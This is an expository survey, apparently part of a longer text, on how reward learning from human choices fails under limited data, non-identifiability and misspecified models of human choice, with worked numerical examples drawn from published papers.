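Real systems have far more than two features. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states reachable in the new environment are very different from those in the old one, the learned reward there depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

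### Learned rewards that fail to train a new agent

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learned reward captures a task well enough to train a new agent to do it. They first trained a reward model and an agent together, using simulated raters' comparisons of the agent's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The raters chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the true reward, so a wrong model of human choice cannot explain the failures they found.

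One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues varied how much practice the first agent got, up to 8 million steps. For each amount, they trained ten reward models and then trained five new agents on each model. When the first agent got more practice, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

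This may be because the clips showed mostly good running after 8 million steps of practice, but ranged from bad to good after 1 million. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new agent, which begins by moving at random. The first agent's success did not reveal this problem, because that agent had already left the region where the reward model was poor.

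A second task used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The first agents rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons barely constrained the rewards there. Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging reduced the spuriously high rewards that single networks gave to unfamiliar states.

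These experiments are small, and in a simpler 10-by-10 grid, extra practice for the first agent did not harm the new ones. They also concern the effects of limited data, rather than uncertainty that no amount of data could remove. Comparisons covering more bad behaviour might have prevented the failure in HalfCheetah.

### What a second environment can settle

Although a change of environment causes trouble after learning, observing behaviour in more than one environment during learning helps identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour driven by the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, which set the weight of future reward relative to present reward, identifies that function up to a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, comparing the two policies yields 40 equations for 20 unknown state values.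 *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the reward from two experts. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

A known deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues show that the way a person's choices change as the deadline approaches separates immediate from future reward, provided the states the person can reach meet certain conditions. Adding another type of feedback in the same environment usually helps less, because most types leave similar aspects of the reward function undetermined, as Skalse and colleagues find.

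### Preferences or mistakes?

All of these results assume that the learner is given a correct model of how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner's only data is the resulting behaviour, p(R).

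Someone who eats cake every evening may love cake and plan well, or may want to lose weight but have little self-control. They may even hate cake and consistently act against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Watching the person in more environments need not help, since a different planner can explain the new behaviour too. So for any policy an agent adopts, some compatible reward function makes that policy fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

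When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a reward function and a planner, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find absurd pairs among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. These pairs are simple because a program describing any pair that fits can already generate the behaviour, and a few more lines of code are enough to build either absurd pair from it.

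Negating both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair of about the same length. This pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans to avoid getting it. An agent that adopted this reward function would aim for the outcomes the person likes least.

Hypotheses of "about the same length" can still differ greatly in probability. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. The proof shows only that simplicity cannot be relied on to favour the true pair over its reversal, not that the two are equally probable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They argue that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what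 they will pay for wine.

One proposed remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A designer might assume, for example, that regret is evidence of a mistake. The Boltzmann formula is another normative assumption, because it treats the options people choose most often as the ones they value most. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that a learner given both the planner and the behaviour can deduce the preferences. With a Boltzmann planner, however, the learner still couldn't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution.

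Other kinds of data could narrow the choice of planner, but they need interpreting too. In a forum exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that could extract beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

### When certainty is warranted

A learner can be certain about a decision without having identified the reward function, provided the same action is best under every reward function that still has appreciable probability. In the chatbot example, it can be sure that raters prefer an accurate answer with citations to an inaccurate one without them, because this preference depends only on w₁ + w₂. It has no grounds for confidence when it must trade accuracy against citations. A single confidence score for the whole reward function would hide this difference. Even the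 justified certainty depends on an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, and behaviour alone cannot establish that assumption.

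## Why does a posterior become certain when every hypothesis is wrong?

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Their probabilities must sum to one, so even if every hypothesis predicts a person's choices badly, the least bad one can end up with almost all the probability. Every hypothesis is wrong if the learner's set leaves out the person's actual reward function, or if the learner uses the wrong formula for human choice. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, regards misspecification as the normal case, because a likelihood almost never matches exactly how the data arose.

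### The closest hypothesis takes the probability

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a running total:

log odds of r₁ over r₂ = log prior odds + Σ log [P(cᵢ | r₁) / P(cᵢ | r₂)], summed over the choices cᵢ

In the long run, the average size of a term decides the outcome. If a person picks A with probability p and a hypothesis predicts q, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

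KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The KL divergence is zero when the prediction is exact and grows as the prediction gets worse. The average term in the running total is KL(p ‖ q₂) − KL(p ‖ q₁), so the log odds drift towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. When the log odds rise steadily, the odds grow exponentially, so a small advantage in fit turns into near-certainty.

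The assistant's three hypotheses about brief answers predict that the user will pick the brief answer 88%, 50% or 12% of the time. A user for whom brevity is worth 0.41 points would pick it 60% of the time, which none of the hypotheses predicts. If the user picks the brief answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds of indifference (50%) over a strong liking for brevity (88%) rise by a factor of 14 billion. The learner is now certain that the user is indifferent, and more comparisons will only strengthen this mistake.

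Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a fixed set of hypotheses, those with the smallest divergence from the data. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but may contain several hypotheses otherwise. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to infinite-dimensional models. Jewson notes that more data generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong likelihood.

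There is still a case for computing the posterior. Jewson reviews an argument that it is the best compromise between giving the observed data a high average log-probability and staying close to the prior. Anyone who accepts this way of scoring beliefs can keep using Bayes' rule with a wrong model, as long as they don't read the result as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

Log-probability penalises surprises heavily, though. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who values A seven points more than B should pick B about once in 1,100 comparisons. If that person also clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, the closest hypothesis is a gap of only 2.9 points. The slips are rare, but a seven-point gap makes them so improbable that they outweigh the correct clicks in the fit.

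The posterior doesn't always concentrate on even the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran regressions that assumed constant noise on data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to worse models with more dimensions. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, traces such failures to sets of hypotheses that do not contain all the mixtures of their members. The posterior can then approach the best mixture of predictions rather than the best single hypothesis.

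### A posterior of the wrong width

When the hypotheses form a continuous range, such as all possible reward gaps, the width of the posterior matters as well as its centre. If the model is correct and data are plentiful, then by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem the posterior is approximately a bell curve. Its spread equals the sampling error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is how much that estimate would vary if the data were collected again. An interval with 95% posterior probability therefore contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

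Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for wrong models. The posterior still approaches a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the two spreads no longer match:

Posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹ / n

Sampling covariance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

Here n is the number of observations. V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, so a large V means that the fit worsens quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. J is the average of s sᵀ, where s is the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood at those best values. It measures how much observations differ in the direction and the amount they shift the estimate. If the model is right, J equals V and the two formulas agree.

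Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The posterior's width depends on how much noise the model assumes. The sandwich formula estimates the noise from the data instead, so it corrects the width when the model assumes too little or too much.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes a variance of 1 but the data have a variance of σ². The 95% posterior interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time, however many observations there are. If σ is below 1, the interval is wider than it needs to be.

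Preference data can also make a posterior too narrow, because the usual likelihood treats every comparison as independent. If a rater sees near-identical pairs in groups of four and repeats the first answer throughout each group, the learner counts four pieces of evidence where there is only one. Its posterior over the reward gap has the right centre but is half as wide as it should be, so a 95% interval contains the true gap only 67% of the time.

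The sandwich formula corrects an interval's width but not its centre, so the interval will still shrink around the wrong value if the closest hypothesis is not the person's true reward function.

The theorem also requires a single best point with positive curvature in every direction, which reward learning often lacks. In the chatbot example, accuracy and citations always occur together, so the curvature is zero along w₁ − w₂, the difference between their weights, and V has no inverse. The posterior can then become too narrow along w₁ + w₂ while keeping its original width along w₁ − w₂.

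### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, showed that when two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior goes to one extreme or the other instead of staying near 50:50, even though neither hypothesis gains on the other on average. They illustrated this with a fair coin and two hypotheses about its bias, and the same numbers work for preferences.

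A person is indifferent between A and B and picks each half the time. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under H1 the person picks A 60% of the time, and under H2 the person picks B 60% of the time. Each pick of A multiplies the odds of H1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the log odds. Each pick of B subtracts 0.405. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, and their value depends only on how many more times the person has picked A than B.

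A lead of 12 picks is enough to push one hypothesis above 99%, because 1.5¹² is about 130. That threshold stays the same however many comparisons there are, but the typical lead produced by chance grows with the square root of their number:

| Comparisons | Typical lead by chance | Runs in which one hypothesis exceeds 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91% |
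| 100,000 | 316 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

When two distinct models are equally wrong, chance determines which one the posterior favors. Huggins and Miller (2020) proved in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* that, with enough data, the posterior probability of the first model is close to 1 about half the time and close to 0 otherwise. A single learner can also switch from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other as more data arrive.

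The winning hypothesis may fit the data badly. With 506 picks of A in 1,000 comparisons, H1 has a probability above 99%, even though it predicted 600 picks, six standard deviations more than the observed number. A separate test of fit would reject both hypotheses. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that one could defend Bayes' rule by blaming the user for leaving the truth out of the comparison. They respond that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is still undesirable in a method of inference.

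Including indifference as a third hypothesis would solve the problem here, but a designer who doesn't know what is missing can't add it.

This false certainty may sound harmless, since a person who is indifferent loses nothing by getting A instead of B. It does harm when the agent uses the inferred reward for other decisions. In the earlier example with a safe action, A was worth 10 under H1 and −20 under H2, B was worth the reverse, and the safe action was worth 4 under both. Let the person's true reward be the average of the two hypotheses, which makes A and B worth −5 each. (With β = 0.0135, a 30-point difference produces the 60:40 split.)

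At even odds, the agent correctly takes the safe action. If it cannot ask, it switches to A or B once its credence in one hypothesis passes 0.8, which takes a lead of only four picks. It makes this mistake in 34% of runs after 10 comparisons and in 92% after 1,000, losing 9 points each time. An agent that ignored the data would do better.

Polarisation requires hypotheses that predict different choices, so it cannot arise between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping.

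The problem is also milder if each hypothesis covers a range of preferences. Suppose the learner compares "A is better by some unknown amount" with "B is better by some unknown amount". Both hypotheses allow gaps close to zero. Across many large datasets from an indifferent person, the posterior probability that A is better is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of the hypotheses exceeds 99% in only 2% of datasets. If the learner assumes too little noise, extreme probabilities become common again, as Yang and Zhu found in an equivalent problem about a measuring balance. For the rater who repeats each answer four times, the share of datasets where this happens rises from 2% to 24%.

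### When one hypothesis is slightly better

Exact ties are unlikely in practice, so Yang and Zhu also studied near-ties. In the preference example, the indifferent person still picks A half the time, but one hypothesis predicts 42% and the other 60%. The first is slightly closer, so the posterior will eventually concentrate on it. Each comparison adds an average of 0.0074 to the log odds in its favor, but after n comparisons the random part of the total has a typical size of 0.364√n. The accumulated advantage doesn't exceed this noise until about 2,400 comparisons.

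Until then, the learner is often confident in the worse hypothesis. After 1,000 comparisons, it assigns that hypothesis a probability above 99% in 14.8% of runs. That share stays above 1% from 36 to 11,611 comparisons. This happens because the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If both erred in the same direction, predicting 40% and 42%, the better one would dominate.

Yang and Zhu tried to explain why biologists so often obtain probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees, including trees that contradict each other. They simulated DNA sequences from a known tree in which some sites mutated faster than others, then analysed the sequences with a model that assumed all sites mutated at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, they accepted a wrong tree at the 99% level in 16.6% of simulations.

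Just as biologists must assume a model of mutation to infer an evolutionary tree, a reward learner must assume a model of human choice to infer a reward function. Each hypothesis combines a tree or reward function with the assumed model, so an error in that model makes every hypothesis wrong, including the one that contains the right tree or reward function.

### Published certainty that depended on the sample

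Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found signs of the same problem in published research. One case was the Smets-Wouters model of the economy, a standard starting point for central bank models. In 2007, Smets and Wouters compared a base version with eight variants that fixed some of its parameters, and one variant received a posterior probability of 0.99.

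Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 bootstrap samples by resampling blocks of the original economic data, then repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of the samples, a single model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five. Resampling only approximates what new data would show, but this much variation is hard to reconcile with a probability of 0.99. Smets and Wouters kept using the base model, which had a probability of 0.01.

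In a second case, researchers used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to infer which of three brain regions received the sound input. The published probability for one region rounded to 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants, some samples conclusively supported a different region.

To find out what causes this instability, they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor, log B, which is the amount that the data add to the log odds. For two linear regression models with normally distributed noise and the same assumed noise variance σ²,

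Var(log B) = (σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

A high variance means that a new sample could easily produce strong support for the other model. The formula gives three conditions that make overconfidence likely. The first is that the models approximate the truth in very different ways, so their best approximations, μ̂₁ and μ̂₂, are far apart. The second is that they are flexible in different ways, as measured by ‖H₁ − H₂‖², where the matrices H₁ and H₂ turn data into each model's predictions. The third is that they assume less noise than the data contain, so the true variance σ*² exceeds the assumed variance σ². The models' distance from the truth does not appear in the formula, but very wrong models can differ more from each other.

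The example of the indifferent person illustrates the first condition. If the two hypotheses predict splits of 73:27 instead of 60:40, a lead of five picks is enough to give one of them a probability of 99%. After 100 comparisons, one hypothesis is above 99% in 62% of runs, up from 27%.

A few widely separated hypotheses are therefore riskier than many similar ones. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, also treat averaging over a finite set of models as especially sensitive to misspecification. A 2024 statistics blog post about the Oelrich paper, also titled *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, notes that statisticians are usually happy with full Bayesian inference for continuous parameters. But the distinction between separate models and continuous parameters isn't sharp,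 because one can embed separate models in a continuous family or divide such a family into separate models. Proposed fixes include tempering the likelihood, bagging and stacking.

The regression formula indicates what causes overconfidence in reward learning but not how large it will be, because human comparisons are yes-or-no data and reward models are large neural networks. The random walk applies more directly, because the log odds are a running total for any sequence of independent choices. It affects learners that update probabilities over a short list of candidate reward functions. A reward model ensemble with fixed, equal weights avoids the random walk, but its members can still agree on a wrong answer, because with enough data, maximum likelihood leads each of them towards the reward functions that predict the choices best.

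### Close in prediction, far off in decisions

A reward learner needs good decisions, and the hypothesis that best predicts people's choices may not provide them. Imagine that raters mostly compare the tone of a chatbot's routine answers, and only 1% of comparisons are between a safe answer and a dangerous one:

| Choice | Share of comparisons | Raters' actual rate | Rate under r₁ | Rate under r₂ |
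|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly over neutral | 99% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Safe over dangerous | 1% | 95% | 95% | 27% |

Hypothesis r₁ ranks both pairs correctly. Hypothesis r₂ puts the dangerous answer one point above the safe one, although raters prefer the safe answer by almost three points. Yet r₂ has the smaller average divergence, 0.011 against 0.021 for r₁, because it is exactly right about tone. After 10,000 comparisons, the log odds in favour of r₂ average about 108. A learner with these two hypotheses becomes certain of r₂ and chooses the dangerous answer.

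*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the loss from optimising the learned reward is at most the largest error, not the average error, in the reward difference between any two answers. This holds if the language model can represent the best policy for every reward function the learner might choose. This limit is 0.44 points for r₁ and 3.9 for r₂.

The closest reward function also depends on which pairs people compare. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, treating changes in the model's own log-probabilities as rewards. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO selects the reward function closest to the true one in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

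Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one adjustable parameter, so it can express only rewards of roughly the form (α, −α, 0). Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, whose true rewards differ by 1, so the best fit has α close to 1. This ranks the second answer last, although it is actually the best. Training therefore lowers the model's average true reward, even with unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If all three pairs were equally common, the best α would be negative and the second answer would correctly rank first.

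A posterior over α would concentrate on the same values, because DPO maximises the same likelihood. Real language models have many more parameters than this one, so the example proves that reversals are possible but not that they are common. Gopalan and colleagues argue that real models are still misspecified, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompts and answers.

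Optimisation can then increase the share of answers that the learner misjudges. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a combination of true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters rewarded. If the relationship between the two changes after deployment, training can favour answers that have the feature but are not acceptable. The paper constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward predicted preferences well in the training data.

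## What happens when the model of human choice is wrong?

A learner can make wrong assumptions about how reliably people choose, which options they considered, what they expect an agent to do next, or which features they care about. Some of these errors only make the learner too confident in the right answer, while others make it confident in the opposite of what the person wants.

### How reliably people choose

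Suppose a person values A one point more than B and chooses with β = 1, so they pick A 73% of the time. The learner starts with even odds on whether A or B is worth one point more, then sees the person choose between them five times.

| β that the learner assumes | Credence in A after 3 of 5 picks | Credence in A after 5 of 5 picks | Runs in which it is over 99% sure of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 0% |
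| 1 | 73% | 99.3% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 12% |

All three learners favour the same hypothesis after the same picks. They differ in how soon they would stop asking questions.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If people never make mistakes, the true reward function fits best whatever β the learner assumes. If they make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example, the true reward function gives a pick of B a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5.

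In the paper's simulations, a learner had 1,000 candidate reward functions and received five pieces of feedback. In some runs, it first estimated β from people pursuing reward functions it already knew. Estimating β worked about as well as knowing its true value and, when people were very noisy, much better than assuming β = 1. It also helped with people who were short-sighted or fixated on the best moment of an experience, though often much less than knowing the bias itself. It did not help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

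The Boltzmann formula fit the choices of extremely short-sighted people well, but it fit them about equally well under every reward function, so the learner could not tell which reward function was theirs. In a study with seven real users, estimating β helped when they gave demonstrations through slippery controls, but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

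### Options the person never considered

To use the Boltzmann formula, a learner also needs to know the set of options that the person chose from, and it often has to guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks they also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

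Suppose the robot assumes β = 1 and gives even odds to the shopper valuing the cheap packet two points more or two points less than the other one. Each purchase of the cheap packet multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis, which is wrong, by 7.4, so after three purchases the robot assigns it a probability of 99.8%. If the robot's model accounted for the shopper seeing only one packet, the purchases would not change the odds.

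Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated the best route available to them on small maps with lava and a goal. They measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of routes. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed widely:

| Did the person have the best route? | The robot's list of routes | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
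| Yes | Missed some of the person's routes and added others | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Included all of the person's routes and added others | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Missed some of the person's routes and added others | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The largest losses occur when the person picks the least bad of several poor routes, and that route is the worst on the robot's list. The robot then infers that the person prefers a long route through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, because it will usually include something worse than the person's choice. This can still fail. The peanut robot's list was too long, and it learned the opposite of the truth because the shopper had only one option.

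### What raters expect the agent to do

Even when the options are clear, raters may not judge them as the learner assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) uses a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and the goal adds 50. A rater might compare one clip in which the car drives three squares away from the goal and collects a coin with another in which it drives three squares towards the goal.

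The first clip has the higher total, −2 against −3. But it leaves the car six squares further from the goal, so a rater who looks ahead considers it 5 points worse and picks the other clip 99.3% of the time. A learner that assumes raters add up the points within each clip can fit this rate only by valuing a coin at −5.

Raters may also doubt that the agent will act well after the action they are judging. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff, which suits a skilled driver but may kill a poor one. They propose that raters judge each action by its value if the agent then behaves as the raters expect, rather than perfectly.

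Suppose a risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, and a safe move is worth 0. A rater who thinks the agent has a 30% chance of winning values the risky move at −0.4, and with β = 1 picks the safe move 60% of the time. A learner that models raters as expecting perfect play would attribute this preference to the value of winning rather than to doubt about the agent, and infer that a win is worth −0.4 instead of 1.

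Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs matter by showing some participants a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and others a video of one that crashed. Participants then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. When participants were extremely confident in their answers, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

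Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's limitations. They prove that, for error-free comparisons of single steps, misjudging an action's value by δ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100δ. But in their simulations, inaccurate beliefs sometimes produced a better agent. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 1.47 when simulated raters knew this and 3.11 when they expected no random moves.

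### Using β as a test of fit

Sometimes the person cares about something that the learner cannot represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who pushes a robot arm down to keep cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so under ordinary Bayesian updating it attributes the push to whichever known feature fits best.

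Their remedy is to infer β along with the reward function. The robot keeps a joint distribution over reward parameters θ and β, and updates it after each human input u:

P(θ, β | u) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If β comes out low for every θ, none of the hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

Suppose the robot considers only whether the person wants cups further from a laptop (+1 point) or nearer to it (−1). The person cares only about the table, and by chance picks the option further from the laptop in 12 of 20 comparisons. With β fixed at 5, the odds that they want distance from the laptop reach 485 million to one. If the robot also considers β = 0, it finds that β = 0 fits the choices 260 billion times better than either hypothesis does at β = 5, and it returns to roughly even odds about the laptop. Allowing β = 0 is a general way for the designer to include indifference among the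 hypotheses without knowing which feature is missing.

This test detects choices that look random under every hypothesis, but it misses errors that make a wrong hypothesis fit well. The peanut shopper buys the same packet every time, so the robot would infer a high β and become more confident in its mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with richer sets of hypotheses, where almost any single input fits some hypothesis. The robot would then need a lot of varied input to detect that no hypothesis fits all of it. A low β also doesn't identify the fault, since careless clicking and a missing feature can both produce one.

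### Which errors are harmless with unlimited data?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a model of human choice as a function f that turns a reward function into behaviour. People follow a different function, g. The learner observes g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and settles on some R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f can produce every behaviour g produces, and that a learner using f would find a reward function equivalent to R* if f were correct.

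Two reward functions can be equivalent in the sense that they have the same best policies, or in the stricter sense that they rank all policies identically:

| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
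| Maximum causal entropy (people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

A learner that overestimates β can still rank the options correctly if it can rescale its rewards to compensate. With unlimited data and rewards of any size, a learner that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 1 infers a reward gap of 0.2 instead of 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A learner with five comparisons and a fixed list of hypotheses cannot rescale its rewards this way, so overestimating β makes it certain too soon.

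Exact equivalence is a demanding standard, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow an error of ε, measured by the distance between reward functions that runs from 0 (identical rankings) to 1. They call f ε-robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, with the same side conditions as before. They prove that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to g exactly when people who follow g act like Boltzmann choosers whose reward function has moved by at most ε.

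They also prove that no continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error below 1 when behaviour differs slightly from the model. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who values A 0.02 points more than B picks A 50.5% of the time. If a small bias lowers that to 49.5%, the learner infers that they prefer B. The distance counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the size of rewards, but this person would lose only 0.02 points by getting B instead of A.

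A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes any factor other than the person's, however close, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Suppose the learner assumes 0.89 and watches the walker who doesn't care about the park. Potential shaping lets it explain the walker's behaviour with a reward of 0.89Φ for entering the park and −Φ for leaving one step later. These cancel only if the later reward is discounted by 0.89. At the person's real factor of 0.9, they add up to −0.01Φ. If Φ is 5,000, the learned reward penalises each visit by 50 points, and observing more behaviour can't rule out that value of Φ. The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes.

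Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of reward functions could remove such cases, as long as the true one stays in the set.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the model of choice as the KL divergence between people's real and assumed behaviour, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

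The first theorem shows that a learner can get a person's reward parameters badly wrong even when its model of their behaviour is almost correct. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset.

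The second theorem rules out such people by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. The expected error is then bounded:

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Because the bound is on the squared error, quartering the divergence only halves the bound on the typical error in θ. The bound also depends heavily on c. For a single Bradley-Terry comparison, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. If reward gaps never exceed 1 point, c is 0.197 and the bound is about 10 times the divergence, but if gaps can reach 7 points, c falls to 0.0009 and the multiple rises to about 2,200.

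In simulations of people who were short-sighted or misunderstood how the environment worked, errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the model of human choice was nearly right. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed model got closer to that policy.

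Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The theorem also assumes that a single reward function fits best, but Skalse and Abate point out that this is false for most real problems. In the park example, changing Φ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the bound is infinite. Better models of people therefore improve only the parts of a reward function that behaviour can reveal.

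### One reward model for people who disagree

Reward models usually pool comparisons from many raters without knowing who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot for university applicants learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, which helps American students from low-income families.

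Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% of users who can't get it and +20 to the other 20%. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 points on average. If all users pick the answer they prefer, 80% of the picks favour leaving it out, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the same direction.

With a flat prior, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 0.9 to 1.9 after 100 comparisons, and from 1.34 to 1.44 after 10,000. More data makes the learner more confident in a value that matches neither the majority's gap of 1 nor the minority's gap of −20. It also makes the learner more confident that the answer with the lower average value is better.

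A better algorithm could not recover the average from these comparisons. If the grant were worth only 2 points to the minority, leaving it out would be better on average, but each person would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if hidden context only adds well-behaved random noise, drawn independently from the same distribution for every option.

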